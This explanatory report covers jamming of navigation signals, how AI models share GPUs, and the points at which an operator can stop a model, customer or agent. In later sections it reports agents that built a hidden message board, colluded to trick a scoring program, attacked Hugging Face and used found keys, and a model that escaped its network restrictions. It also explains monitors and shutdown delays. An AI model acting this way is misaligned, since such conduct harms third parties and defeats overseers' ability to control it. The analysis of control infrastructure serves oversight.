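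Betz and Goldstein had already criticised BOC(2,2) in 2002, when they assessed designs for a new civil GPS signal. They calculated that it would interfere too much with existing civil receivers and would be disrupted by high-powered M-code transmissions. They preferred BOC(5,1) or BOC(5,2), which put their power about 5 MHz from the centre, in the gap between civil GPS and the M-code.

Such a signal might have helped civilians too. The jammer in the example would disable a BOC(5,1) receiver only within about 5 kilometres, so people further away who lost civil GPS could have switched to the BOC(5,1) signal. A military that wanted to block both signals would have had to jam both parts of the band. The treaty instead put the new civil signals close to the old one, where the same noise covers them all.

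### The 2006 revision

The treaty required the parties to work "without delay" on improving BOC(1,1). Hein writes that the Europeans were not entirely satisfied with it because it was safe for the other signals but less accurate than the band allowed. A receiver times a signal best when the signal changes sharply, and sharp changes require power further from the centre, where the M-code also is.

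Hein's team wrote a program that combined two, three or four BOC spectra and tested the mixtures for accuracy and security. After running for more than a day, it produced a clear winner, multiplexed binary offset carrier (MBOC) modulation. MBOC puts ten elevenths of the power in BOC(1,1) and one eleventh in BOC(6,1), whose humps lie about 6 MHz from the centre frequency, at the inner edge of the M-code's range. Hein invited the American engineers to an informal, unminuted meeting in Munich in 2005. It was due to last a week, but the Americans agreed after the first day. The joint working group formally adopted the design in 2006.

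In Inside GNSS, Hein puts the typical tracking error with a strong signal at about 0.1 metres for BOC(1,1) and about 0.06 metres for MBOC. Tracking error is the error in timing one satellite's signal, expressed as a distance, and the error in a user's position is usually larger. MBOC also has 30 to 40 percent less error from signals that bounce off buildings, at the delays most common in cities.

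The military disadvantage was small. According to Ávila Rodríguez's coefficients, an MBOC receiver is about 0.3 dB harder to jam with the example's noise than a BOC(1,1) receiver. If the Americans disabled Galileo's open service out to 50 kilometres, they would lose the M-code within 5.6 kilometres of the jammer instead of 5.4.

The agreement specifies the spectrum but lets each side choose how to produce it. Galileo adds the two components, while the new civil GPS signal switches between them, using BOC(6,1) for 4 of every 33 chips in one of its two parts. Lohan, Bhuiyan and Hurskainen, in *Innovation*, point out that a simple mass-market receiver can use only the low-frequency component and leave the other to more demanding equipment. For jamming, the waveform matters much less than the spectrum, so both sides could keep their preferred method without reopening the security question.

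### Jamming in 2025 and 2026

Recent jamming shows little sign of sparing civil navigation. The European Space Agency's *No signal left behind* (2026) cites a count of more than 10,000 ships affected by malicious interference in the second quarter of 2025, eight times as many as in the first quarter. That count may include spoofing, in which an attacker broadcasts false signals to mislead receivers instead of drowning out the real ones. During the war with Iran in 2026, interference of uncertain origin made many ships near the Strait of Hormuz appear to be on land.

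The 2004 plan protected civilians only by their distance from the jammer, and distance protects them less when the jammer is in orbit. Hills and the horizon greatly limit the reach of a transmitter on the ground, but one in space can cover a whole region at once. *Russia Has Been Jamming GPS from Space Since 2019* (Goward, 2026) describes how researchers in Texas and at Stanford traced a powerful source of interference to Russian satellites.

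Encryption and digital signatures do not solve the problem either. Galileo now signs the data in its open signal so that receivers can detect forgeries, but a receiver must be able to read a message to verify its signature. A Finnish study found that strong jamming can overcome the signing service, according to RNTF's *Galileo ONSMA impacted by jamming* (2026), a post by a foundation that campaigns for more resilient navigation.

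GPS and Galileo also broadcast open signals near 1176 MHz, about 400 MHz below the shared centre frequency, so a receiver that can use both bands may keep working if a jammer covers only the upper one. This separates the signals much more widely than any modulation can within a single band, but it helps only civilians who own such a receiver, and only until someone jams the lower band as well.

Even a military test at home can put civilians at risk. In May 2026, a light medical evacuation aircraft crashed in New Mexico's Capitan Mountains during GPS interference testing at the nearby White Sands Missile Range, killing all four people on board. The US National Transportation Safety Board is investigating whether the jamming contributed to the crash.

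## What do AI models on the same machines share, and what does separating them cost?

Unlike a navigation satellite, which transmits all the time, an AI model may need its chips for only a few seconds in every minute. Operators therefore save money by putting many customers, and often many models, on the same graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that run most AI. Engineers call each of these customers or models a tenant. When one tenant crashes or has to stop, the effect on the others depends on what they share.

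### Many users, one copy

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, the chip must read the model's weights from memory, about 26 gigabytes (GB) for a model with 13 billion parameters at 16-bit precision. One reading can serve many users, so the serving system groups their requests into a batch and produces the next token for each request at the same time.

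These users share the weights, the chip and the running program, but each request has its own cache of intermediate results, which saves the system from reprocessing the whole conversation for every token. *Aegaeon* (Xiang, Li and colleagues, 2025) puts the cache for one 13-billion-parameter model at 800 kilobytes per token, so a 2,000-token conversation takes up 1.6 GB.

The operator can stop serving one user by dropping that user's request from the batch, without interrupting the others. But a crash ends the program and erases every cache in the GPU's memory, so everyone in the batch loses their unfinished answer unless the system has saved a copy elsewhere.

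Batching works only for requests to the same model. According to *SUN* (2026), platforms that give each model its own GPUs therefore leave the GPUs for unpopular models partly idle while users of popular models wait in a queue.

Customers with their own versions of a model can still share a batch if the versions differ only slightly. The operator keeps one base model and adds a small set of extra weights, called an adapter, for each customer. In LoRA, a common type of adapter, the base model multiplies its input x by a matrix W, and the adapted model computes Wx + B(Ax), where A and B are the customer's two thin matrices. If W has 4,096 rows and columns, it holds 16.8 million numbers. If A has 16 rows and B has 16 columns, together they hold 131,072, less than 1 percent as many. W is the same for every customer, so the chip can multiply all their inputs by it at once.

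Deleting one adapter disables one customer's version and leaves the others running, although that customer may still be able to call the base model. An order to disable the base model would stop every customer's adapted version, because no adapter works without it. Disabling the base model can also break products that use several models. In *Prism*, Yu, Qiao and colleagues (2025) observe that agent systems often combine a central reasoning model with fine-tuned or LoRA models for particular tasks.

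### Models that take turns

Most models on a large platform get little traffic. Xiang and colleagues, from Peking University and Alibaba, counted 779 models on Alibaba's cloud. The least-used 94.1 percent of these models received 1.35 percent of requests but occupied 17.7 percent of about 30,000 GPUs.

One remedy is to load a model when a request arrives and remove it when the answer is finished. This saves less than one might expect, because answers take a long time. If requests for a model arrive at random at a rate of λ per second and each takes T seconds, the chance that the model is busy at a given moment is:

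1 − e^(−λT)

For Alibaba's little-used models, λ averaged 0.037 and T was 16.79 seconds, so about 46 percent of them are busy at any moment. A hundred such models together receive only 3.7 requests a second, but about 46 of them each need a GPU at the same time.

Alibaba's system, Aegaeon, switches a GPU between models in the middle of an answer. Suppose three models share a GPU, and each can produce a token every 25 milliseconds for readers who need only one every 100 milliseconds. Each model in turn runs for 3 seconds and produces 120 tokens. The three turns, plus 3 seconds of switching, take 12 seconds, which is how long 120 tokens last a reader. The system holds tokens back and releases them steadily, so readers don't notice the pauses.

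This works only if switching is quick. Starting a 13-billion-parameter model in the ordinary way took up to 26.9 seconds. Aegaeon leaves the serving program running and replaces only the weights and caches, which takes less than a second.

In tests, Aegaeon served up to 70 models on 16 GPUs within its speed targets. Xiang and colleagues call this seven models per GPU, but they count only the ten GPUs that generated answers, not the six that processed prompts. In production, 47 models that had occupied 1,192 GPUs ran on 213, a reduction of 82 percent. Average GPU utilisation, previously between 13.3 and 33.9 percent, rose to 48.1 percent. Some capacity was deliberately left spare to cover peaks in demand and faults. Alibaba Cloud (2025) confirms that Aegaeon's core technologies run in Model Studio, its commercial model platform.

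The models that Aegaeon serves share the running program, the cache memory and a store of weights in the host computer's main memory. An operator could stop one model by giving it no more turns, leaving more time for the others. A crash in the shared program would interrupt every model then using that GPU. Xiang and colleagues measured speed and capacity but did not inject faults, so their results don't show how quickly the other models would recover.

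Other systems share the hardware differently. Prism moves memory between models on the same GPU in 2-megabyte pieces, so an idle model can use less memory while staying on the GPU. According to Yu and colleagues, this can cut costs by more than half, and companies use Prism's memory software on clusters totalling more than 10,000 GPUs. *LLMs in Cloud* (2026) describes SLINFER, which raised serving capacity by 47 to 62 percent through sharing alone.

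Models that share machines can also affect each other when nothing has gone wrong. In *Cross-Model Autoscaling for Shared LLM Serving*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) point out that once every GPU is busy, one model can gain capacity only if another loses it. Their controller estimates how far each model falls short of the service it needs and moves capacity to the models with the largest shortfalls. It cut the 95th-percentile delay, which only the slowest 5 percent of requests exceed, by 12 to 79 percent compared with an existing controller.

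ModelLess, a system developed at Ant Group, puts idle models to sleep, keeping their weights in the host computer's memory and lending their GPUs to less urgent work (Shi, Wu and colleagues, 2026). GLM-5.2, a large Chinese model, wakes in about 4 seconds, compared with more than 4 minutes for a full restart. *ModelLess* estimates, from a week of traffic on 1,100 GPUs, that the platform could have lent out up to 38 percent of GPU time, but less than 8 percent with a four-minute restart. The owner of a lent GPU sometimes has to wait to get it back. In a trial on one machine, the typical request got its first token in under 0.2 seconds, but about one in a hundred waited 10 seconds or more.

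### Dividing one chip

Two programs can also run on the same GPU at the same time. NVIDIA, the main maker of these chips, offers a software method for this, Multi-Process Service (MPS), and a hardware method, Multi-Instance GPU (MIG).

Under MPS, each program has its own memory addresses, but all of them run inside one shared working environment on the GPU. A fatal fault in one program can destroy that environment and stop the others. NVIDIA's *When to Use MPS* gives an example with three GPUs and four programs. Program A runs on the first GPU, B on the first and second, C on the second, and D on the third. If A has a fatal fault, A, B and C all have to exit, and only D keeps running. C has to exit even though it shares no GPU with A, because B runs on both of their GPUs.

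A forced stop can do similar damage. If an engineer kills a program in the usual way while its work is still on the GPU, the other programs may hang or produce corrupted results, and all of them have to restart. MPS has a separate command that ends one program's GPU work first, so the engineer can then kill that program without harming the rest.

Researchers are trying to let programs share a GPU without one program's fault stopping the others. Liu, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Characterization-Guided GPU Fault Resilience in NVIDIA MPS*, modified NVIDIA's open-source driver code so that a memory-access fault stops only the program that caused it. They cite a study of more than 2 million GPU-hours in which such faults made up 94 percent of all faults. Other faults occur in closed software that they could not change, so they kept a standby program ready, which restored full speed in 355 milliseconds.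 NVIDIA's newer drivers can also contain some of these faults, but only if each program has a fixed share of the processors and cannot borrow idle ones.

MIG physically divides the chip into as many as seven partitions. According to NVIDIA's *MIG User Guide*, each has its own path through the memory system, so a busy or faulty partition cannot slow down the others. Some hardware faults still affect other partitions. According to NVIDIA's *GPU Node Triage*, a contained memory error on the A100 chip requires restarting only the affected program, but after an uncontained error, technicians have to let the work in the other partitions finish and then reset the entire GPU.

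The partitions also come in a few fixed sizes, and Liu and colleagues note that an operator has to clear running work before changing them. NVIDIA lists seven partitions of 23 GB each as one option for its GB200, but the models in Alibaba's workload averaged 25.1 GB, slightly too big for one of these partitions. MIG can separate small models from each other, but GLM-5.2 needs 373 GB for its weights and runs across eight GPUs. A model this large needs whole chips, which ModelLess allocates in complete groups.

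Weaker methods of separating programs can appear to isolate them. Time-slicing, in which programs take turns on a GPU, provides no isolation, according to AWS's *Use multi-instance GPUs (MIG) with NVIDIA GPUs on Amazon EKS*. On AMD's chips, an administrator can use a software setting to hide some GPUs from a program, but AMD's *GPU reset behavior on XGMI systems* warns that this does not change which GPUs reset together after a fault.

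### Ten pools or one

Galileo's designers gave up some accuracy to keep their signals separate from those of GPS. For AI operators, the main drawback of separating models is that more chips sit idle, and a simple calculation gives the number.

Suppose ten models each handle an average of 10 requests at once. The number follows a Poisson distribution, so its standard deviation is the square root of its mean. The operator provides enough slots, each handling one request at a time, to cover the mean plus three standard deviations.

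- Separate pools: each model needs 10 + 3 × √10, or about 19.5 slots, so ten models need about 195.
- One shared pool: the mean is 100 and the standard deviation is 10, so the pool needs 100 + 3 × 10, or 130 slots.

Separation therefore takes 50 percent more slots. The shared pool needs fewer because one model's busy moments usually coincide with another's quiet ones. The shared pool also runs short only about 0.2 percent of the time, while at least one of the ten separate pools is short about 2.5 percent of the time. But when the shared pool runs short, users of all ten models may have to wait.

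The saving depends heavily on how popular the models are:

| Average simultaneous requests per model | Number of models | Slots in separate pools | Slots in one shared pool | Saving from sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.62 (Alibaba's little-used models) | 100 | 299 | 86 | 71% |
| 10 | 10 | 195 | 130 | 33% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 10,949 | 10,300 | 6% |

A popular model can have its own chips at little extra cost because it keeps them busy. One of Alibaba's top models ran on a cluster of more than 2,000 GPUs. Separate chips are expensive for the many models that hardly anyone uses.

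A model can't use a free slot until its weights are on the chip, and the calculation leaves out this loading time. If loading takes four minutes, a shared pool behaves much like ten separate ones. The calculation also doesn't include the memory that the weights take up. Ten 13-billion-parameter models need 260 GB for their weights alone, more than three 80 GB GPUs can hold.

Real demand also differs from the Poisson demand assumed in the example. Yu and colleagues studied traffic from two inference companies and a public model-comparison site, and found that groups of models tend to become busy together. If all ten models in the example peaked at the same time, the shared pool would also need 195 slots, so sharing would save nothing. For many of the models studied, the standard deviation of the request rate exceeded its mean, whereas in the example it is about a third of the mean. The calculation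 also includes no spare chips for breakdowns.

### What customers pay to be separate

Cloud companies sell several degrees of separation. Customers of a shared endpoint all send requests to the same address and pay by the token. Reserved capacity guarantees a set processing rate, though not necessarily on particular chips. A dedicated cluster gives one customer or model whole machines. Any of these can be tied to a region, so requests stay within one country or group of data centres.

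The shared-endpoint prices below come from Anthropic's *Claude Model Pricing* and are for Claude Opus 4.7 on Amazon's Bedrock platform. The reserved-capacity prices are Microsoft's hourly rates for OpenAI models on its Azure cloud, as reported by Finout, which sells software for managing cloud costs.

| Arrangement | Cost |
|---|---|
| Shared endpoint, any region | $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens |
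| Shared endpoint, fixed region | $5.50 and $27.50 |
| Reserved capacity, any region | $1.00 per unit per hour, with a minimum of 15 units |
| Reserved capacity, fixed region | $2.00 per unit per hour, with a minimum of 25 to 50 units |
| Dedicated GPUs for each model | 1,192 GPUs instead of 213 for Alibaba's 47 models |

Fixing the region where a model runs adds 10 percent to the price of a shared endpoint but doubles the price of reserved capacity. Anthropic's *Data residency* lists the same 10 percent surcharge for keeping requests to its newer models within the United States. The surcharge may be smaller for a shared regional endpoint because it still pools many customers. The companies don't say how much of the extra charge is profit, so these prices don't show what separation costs them.

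The minimum sizes matter most to small customers. Fifteen units at the global rate cost about $10,950 a month, and the smallest regional deployment costs about $36,500. Redress Compliance, a consultancy that negotiates software contracts, puts the price for customers who commit in advance at $260 per global unit for a month, compared with about $730 at the hourly rate. But Microsoft sells global and regional reservations separately, so a customer who has to move from one to the other cannot transfer the discount.

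Restricting requests to a fixed region can also make the service less reliable at busy times. Anthropic says global endpoints on Bedrock route requests wherever they can to maximise availability. A regional endpoint cannot use spare capacity in a data centre on another continent.

An isolated government cloud goes further, with its own machines, accounts and management software. In the pooling example, if one of the ten models moved to an isolated cloud, it would need 19.5 slots for an average of 10 requests, or 1.95 slots per request, compared with 1.3 in the shared pool. The government would therefore pay for roughly 50 percent more computing capacity per request, plus the cost of separate buildings, staff and security checks. The operator's total would rise only from 130 slots to 138.

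### Isolation and the off switch

Isolation prevents tenants from reading each other's data and from slowing or crashing each other. To disable a tenant, an operator has to identify it, stop every copy and prevent it from starting again, and isolation guarantees none of these steps. MPS has a command that removes one program cleanly, even though it contains faults poorly. Stopping a program in one MIG partition doesn't disable it if the scheduling software restarts it on another GPU, even though MIG contains faults well.

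NVIDIA notes that monitoring tools attribute all activity under MPS to the MPS server, the program that manages sharing of the GPU. An engineer who notices suspicious activity on the GPU therefore cannot tell from those tools which tenant is responsible.

Serving systems also restart models by design. In ModelLess, a sleeping model may appear to be off because it uses no GPU and costs the customer nothing, but it still has an address, and the next request wakes it. If an engineer deletes the running instances, the system rebuilds them for as long as the customer's service exists. To disable the model, the operator has to remove the service or block its requests. About 3,000 of the about 4,000 GPUs in the fleet that Shi and colleagues studied belonged to services with no customer traffic, which the platform kept ready for later tests or a return to an older version.

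A dedicated cluster is much easier to shut down, because the operator can cut its power without affecting anyone else's chips. This disables the customer who uses the cluster, but not a model that also runs on a shared endpoint. Global routing causes a similar problem, because closing one region may send its requests to another region.

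## At which points can one model, customer or agent be stopped?

Suppose a travel agency's booking program uses a hosted AI model to draft an email. The program sends its request with an access key, a secret string that identifies the agency's account. The operator's gateway, the entry point for outside traffic, checks the key and passes the request on. A routing table lists each model's endpoints, the addresses where its individual deployments take requests. Behind the endpoint, a running copy of the model writes the email. Before that copy could start, its machine had to load the model's weights and, if the operator stores them encrypted, fetch the decryption key.

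The operator can stop the request at any of these points, or at a lower level by shutting off the whole cluster of machines or its electricity. The times in the table are approximate because they depend on how the operator built its system.

| Stopping point | What stops | How fast | Who else loses service | What may keep running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account or access key | One customer's new requests | Seconds, or up to hours if temporary passes stay valid | Every program that uses the same key | The customer's other accounts, including those on other clouds |
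| Gateway | Requests that match a rule, such as a model's name | Seconds to minutes | Anyone else who fits the rule | Traffic that enters another way, such as a partner's private connection |
| Routing table | New requests to one model | Seconds to minutes | Products built on that model | Answers in progress, and fine-tuned versions under other names |
| Model endpoint | One deployment of a model | Seconds, or longer if answers may finish | Every customer of that endpoint | The same model at other endpoints |
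| Running copy | One program on one set of chips | Seconds | Users in the same batch, and sometimes other programs on the chip | Other copies, and any replacement that starts automatically |
| Decryption key for the weights | New copies of the model | At each copy's next restart, perhaps weeks later | Any other model under the same key | Copies already in memory, and unencrypted copies anywhere |
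| Cluster | All work on those machines | Minutes | Every tenant of the cluster | The same model in other clusters |
| Power | Everything on that supply | At once, unless backup power takes over | Every tenant on that supply | Other data centres, and tasks that the model started elsewhere |

### Why a stop is rarely instant

Most of these stops take effect only when some part of the system next checks for permission. Many services check a customer's key once and then issue a temporary pass, so they don't have to look up the account for every request. If passes last an hour and the operator closes the account at noon, a program that got its pass at 11:59 can keep using the service until 12:59. If passes are issued at random times, programs have half an hour left on average.

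Checking every request closes this gap but takes many more lookups. If 2,000 programs each send five requests a second, the gateway has to consult the central list of permissions 10,000 times a second. Remembering each answer for 30 seconds reduces that to about 67 lookups a second, but a program can then continue for up to 30 seconds after the operator revokes its permission. The operator also has to decide what the gateway should do when it can't reach the list. Letting every program in would include the stopped ones, while keeping every program out would turn a fault in one small service into an outage for all 2,000.

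Work in progress adds to the delay. An ordinary answer is short, about 17 seconds on average for the little-used models on Alibaba's cloud, so an operator can usually let it finish. An agent's task may last for hours, but it consists of many separate requests, so a block at the gateway stops the agent at its next request. For example, an agent that works for six hours and calls its model every 20 seconds makes 1,080 requests.

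Stopping an agent in the middle of a task can leave a mess. If the agent was moving a company's files to a new storage system, some files will be in the old place and some in the new. Any copying program the agent launched will also keep running, because it doesn't need the model. To stop the task too, someone has to end that program and cancel the agent's access to the storage system, which may belong to a different company from the one that runs the model.

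### Withholding the key to the weights

An operator that encrypts its weights can keep the key on a separate key server. When a machine starts a copy of the model, its hardware produces an attestation, a signed report of the chip and software in use. The key server checks the report against an approved list and releases the key if they match. The machine then decrypts the weights into a protected part of its memory.

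To disable the model, the operator sets the key server to refuse requests for the model's key. This works even on machines that belong to someone else, such as a partner's cloud, as long as they hold the weights only in encrypted form. It also works when a serving system automatically restarts a copy that an engineer has stopped, because the new copy can't decrypt the weights.

How many models and sites an operator stops by withholding a key depends on how it has assigned its keys. If one key unlocks the storage for ten models, withholding it will eventually stop all ten. For finer control, the operator can encrypt each model with its own key, then encrypt that key separately for each cloud or region. It can then refuse the key to one site and continue to supply the others.

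Withholding the key doesn't stop a running copy, which has already decrypted its weights and might run for weeks before a restart. One remedy is a lease, which requires the serving program to renew its permission at regular intervals and erase the weights if the key server refuses. Short leases make stops faster but also make key server outages more disruptive. A 15-minute outage would stop every copy of every model if leases lasted ten minutes, but only about 1 percent of copies if leases lasted 24 hours and came up for renewal evenly through the day. With 24-hour leases, however, a deliberate stop could take a whole day to reach the last copy.

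A lease works only if the serving program enforces it, so the attestation has to cover the software as well as the chip. Like Galileo's PRS, the scheme also depends on secrecy. Once someone has an unencrypted copy of the weights, the key server has no control over that copy.

### Other clouds and fine-tuned descendants

A developer may sell the same model through several companies, each with its own accounts and gateways. Anthropic sells its Claude models directly and also through Amazon's Bedrock, where customers sign in with Amazon accounts. Closing a customer's account with one company doesn't close the customer's account with the other. To stop the model itself, as Anthropic did with two Claude models in June 2026, a developer must stop it on every platform that offers it.

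Fine-tuned versions are harder to find. A customer who fine-tunes a model may end up with an adapter, which cannot run without the base model, or with a complete new set of weights. The complete set is a separate file, usually with its own name and endpoint, so it keeps running after the operator removes the parent model from the routing table. It may well retain the ability that led to the order. An operator can trace these versions only if it has recorded which model each one came from, and it can do that only for training on its own platform. If the developer has published the weights, other people can fine-tune and run them on their own chips, and the developer controls none of the points in the table.

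To disable one of its own models completely, an operator could therefore block the model's name at the gateway, then stop the running copies and withhold the key so that none of them can restart.

### Microsoft and Unit 8200

In August 2025 the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was using Microsoft's Azure cloud to store and process intercepted phone calls of Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank. Microsoft opened a review. On 25 September its vice-chair, Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had "ceased and disabled a set of services" to a unit of Israel's defence ministry.

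Microsoft disabled particular Azure subscriptions. A subscription is a billing unit that groups some of a customer's machines, storage and other services under its own access rules, so Microsoft could disable some of the ministry's subscriptions and leave others running. According to Jewish News' *Microsoft blocks Israel from accessing Gaza intelligence data on its cloud servers*, the disabled services included specific cloud storage and AI services. Smith wrote that the decision did not affect Microsoft's cybersecurity work for Israel and other countries in the Middle East.

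Smith also said that Microsoft had not looked at the ministry's own data. The review used Microsoft's business records, including financial statements, internal documents and messages. An operator can therefore cut off a customer without reading the customer's files, which matters to the cloud's other customers. But an operator can learn much less about what a customer is doing from business records than from the files themselves. Microsoft might not have been able to tell whether another of the ministry's subscriptions held similar recordings.

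The unit appears to have moved the recordings out of Microsoft's data centre in the Netherlands within days of the first article, according to Guardian reporting reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Intelligence sources said it planned to transfer them to Amazon's cloud. Neither the Israeli military nor Amazon responded to the newspaper's request for comment. Microsoft acted about seven weeks after that article, so the cutoff probably ended the unit's use of certain tools but not the surveillance.

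Some critics thought Microsoft had chosen too small a target. Human Rights Watch (2025), Amnesty International and other groups asked it to suspend all business that was contributing to grave abuses by the Israeli military and other government bodies. On that view, some of the subscriptions that Microsoft left running were also contributing to abuses and belonged to the residual share.

### Forty agents with one key

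If a company gives 40 agents the same access key, the gateway cannot tell from the key which agent sent a request. If one agent starts deleting customers' records, revoking the key will also stop the 39 that were working properly. The company could first give new keys to those 39, but it would have to know which agent to leave out. It would also have to keep the new keys away from that agent, which is difficult if all 40 run under the same login on the same machine.

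Agents may also use keys that nobody gave them. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents used developer keys they had found online to get data from the US Census Bureau. The bureau could block such a key, but that would also block the key's rightful owner, and the agent might have found other keys.

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving each instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session, its own identifier. The paper compares this to identifying a particular Boeing 747 rather than the type of aircraft. Anyone dealing with the instance could look up information about it. The proposal is partly meant to help people who may not know whom to contact to shut down a malfunctioning system.

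An identifier helps with shutting down an agent only if the agent cannot use another agent's identifier. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by extending OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, two widely used standards for logging in and granting access. In its design, the user and the agent have separate credentials, and a third credential records what the user has allowed the agent to do. A website could then reject one agent without locking out its user or the user's other agents.

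Agents that start other agents complicate this, but the identifiers can record which agent started which. If agent 7 starts agents 7.1 and 7.2, and 7.2 starts 7.2.1, the operator can stop 7.2 and everything below it while 7 and 7.1 continue. For this to work, every service the agents use must check the full identifier, and either the credentials must expire quickly or the services must check a list of revoked ones. A later paper by Chan and colleagues, *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, also proposes rollbacks, which void or undo an agent's actions and could help with the half-moved files in the earlier example.

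Such identifiers have drawbacks. A permanent record of which person sent which agent where would be valuable to advertisers, police and thieves. Websites would also have to turn away agents without identifiers, because otherwise a badly behaved agent could avoid the system by leaving its identifier off.

### Which of the 1,200?

Identifiers let an operator stop a particular agent, but the operator still has to decide which agent to stop. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' cybersecurity skills by giving agents difficult hacking tasks. The agents ran in separate sandboxes (isolated virtual computers). OpenAI had not intended them to communicate, but they found a way to leave one another messages.

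METR and Redwood Research, which study the risks of advanced AI, investigated at OpenAI's invitation. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that between 7 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents used the unauthorised message board to help each other cheat. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Most often, they wanted to learn how the test's scoring program worked so that they could trick it.

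An engineer who had known all this on 13 July could have drawn the target in several ways.

| Target | What the stop would miss | What it would also catch |
|---|---|---|
| The agent that set up the message board | More than 50 agents that posted within hours, and the agent that took over its work | Nothing |
| The 700 agents that joined the attack | About 500 others that used the board | Nothing |
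| Every agent running the main model involved | Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, with roughly 5 percent of the activity | Any work by that model unconnected with the board |
| Every run of the hacking test | Code and stolen credentials already outside OpenAI | Agents that were doing the test honestly |

Stopping individual agents would have achieved little. The agent that set up the board passed its work to another agent, which had the same task but a larger budget and later organised much of the cheating. Some agents volunteered to end their own runs so that the others could learn from the result. The group also kept changing, because agents that read the board often took up goals they found there. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes one agent that recognised it should not attack a real company and paused, after which another agent posted an instruction to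 go ahead, with a six-minute deadline.

OpenAI had already broken up the group once by accident. In early July the agents overloaded a shared software service, and the security team rebuilt it, wiping the agents' message board without understanding its importance. By 8 July the agents had a new one. After a security alert on 19 July, OpenAI began stopping the active runs of the hacking test. It later quarantined the main model's weights and delayed its largest training runs. OpenAI reports no effect on customers' data or on how its products worked, which would make the collateral share among customers zero.

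The residual share is harder to estimate. The agents had run code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and collected credentials there. Stopping the agents at OpenAI would stop new instructions but would not delete that code or cancel those credentials, and Hugging Face had to clean up its own systems. Hugging Face had disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, three days before OpenAI's alert.

### One job or all of them

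OpenAI has stopped its research models at several levels, the narrowest of which is a single session. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a monitor that follows a model through a long task and pauses the session if the model seems to be working around a restriction. The user can then inspect the session and let it continue if the alarm was false. Before it had this monitor, OpenAI dealt with the same model's misbehaviour by pausing all internal use of it.

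The next level up is a job, such as a training run or an evaluation. On 20 September 2026 a research model in training got around its network restrictions and reached a chatbot on the public internet. TechSpot reports that monitoring software raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run went on for another two and a half hours before someone stopped it by hand.

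OpenAI then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, along with any use of them with tools, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). The pause was to last until the company had confirmed that the gap in its network restrictions was closed and had tested the system further. The pause seems to have begun several days after the escape, since *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) places the decision within hours of a company disclosure on Friday 25 September.

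The pause was broad because the model had exposed a weakness in OpenAI's network controls. Other jobs that relied on the same controls might have escaped in the same way, so stopping only the first job would not have removed the danger. Similarly, when electrical engineers find that a whole batch of breakers is defective, it may be wise to switch off every circuit that depends on them, including those that haven't yet failed.

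In November, OpenAI's *Control Room* described a central system that tracks every research job that uses a model and can halt a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), from the Chinese news site ifeng, explains the mechanism. A monitor sends Control Room the job's identification number. When the job next asks a model for output, the serving system checks whether the job still has permission and refuses if it doesn't. The delay of up to 35 seconds comes from cached permissions, and OpenAI is trying to shorten it.

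In 35 seconds, at 25 milliseconds a token, one agent could write 1,400 more tokens, enough for many commands, and 1,200 agents could write almost 1.7 million. The 35 seconds also cover only the last step. If the system had worked as described on 20 September, with a person ordering the stop on acknowledging the alert, the time the model ran after its escape would have fallen from about 2 hours and 48 minutes to at most 18 minutes and 35 seconds, nearly all of it spent noticing the problem.

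After the July incident, OpenAI said that it was using significantly more computing power to monitor its models' reasoning, so that it could intervene more quickly. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* puts the extra computing for safety monitoring at about 20 percent during development, and calls this "a severe efficiency tax" on AI research.

Cutting off a job's model output doesn't necessarily stop what the job has already started. A program that an agent has started in its sandbox may keep running, and so may anything the agent has installed on another company's servers. A job can also include many agents, and cutting off its output interrupts all of them, even if only one has misbehaved.

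The 35-second figure also doesn't measure the effect on other jobs. Refusing one job's requests should not affect others on the same chips, much as a serving system can drop one user from a batch. But a job waiting for the stopped job's results would be delayed or fail. The way Control Room handles its own faults poses a larger risk to other jobs. According to 凤凰网, if Control Room breaks down or someone tampers with it, the serving system refuses all requests from the jobs Control Room covers until it recovers. A breakdown would therefore stop every research job on OpenAI's most advanced models, even though no one had chosen a job to stop. OpenAI's customer services run separately and have their own procedures for withdrawing a model.

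## What happened when two Claude models were restricted in June 2026?

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later it withdrew both from every customer, although the US Commerce Department had ordered it to cut off only foreign nationals.

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 run on the same underlying model but have different safeguards, according to Anthropic. Fable 5, which was for the general public, has smaller AI systems called classifiers that detect requests about hacking, biology and chemistry, as well as attempts to copy the model's abilities. When a classifier detects one, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Mythos 5 does not redirect hacking requests in this way. Anthropic offered it only to members of Project Glasswing, a programme in which selected organisations use Anthropic's strongest models to find and repair flaws in important software.

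Other companies sold Fable 5 too. AWS (2026) offered it through its own Bedrock service and through a platform that Anthropic runs and AWS bills for. GitHub (2026) added it to Copilot, its coding assistant.

### From the order to the restoration

At 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. The company now needed a licence to give any foreign national, including its own employees, access to either model anywhere in the world. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg report reprinted as News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the rules treat people as foreign if they are neither citizens nor lawful residents of the United States, and organisations as foreign if they are incorporated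 elsewhere.

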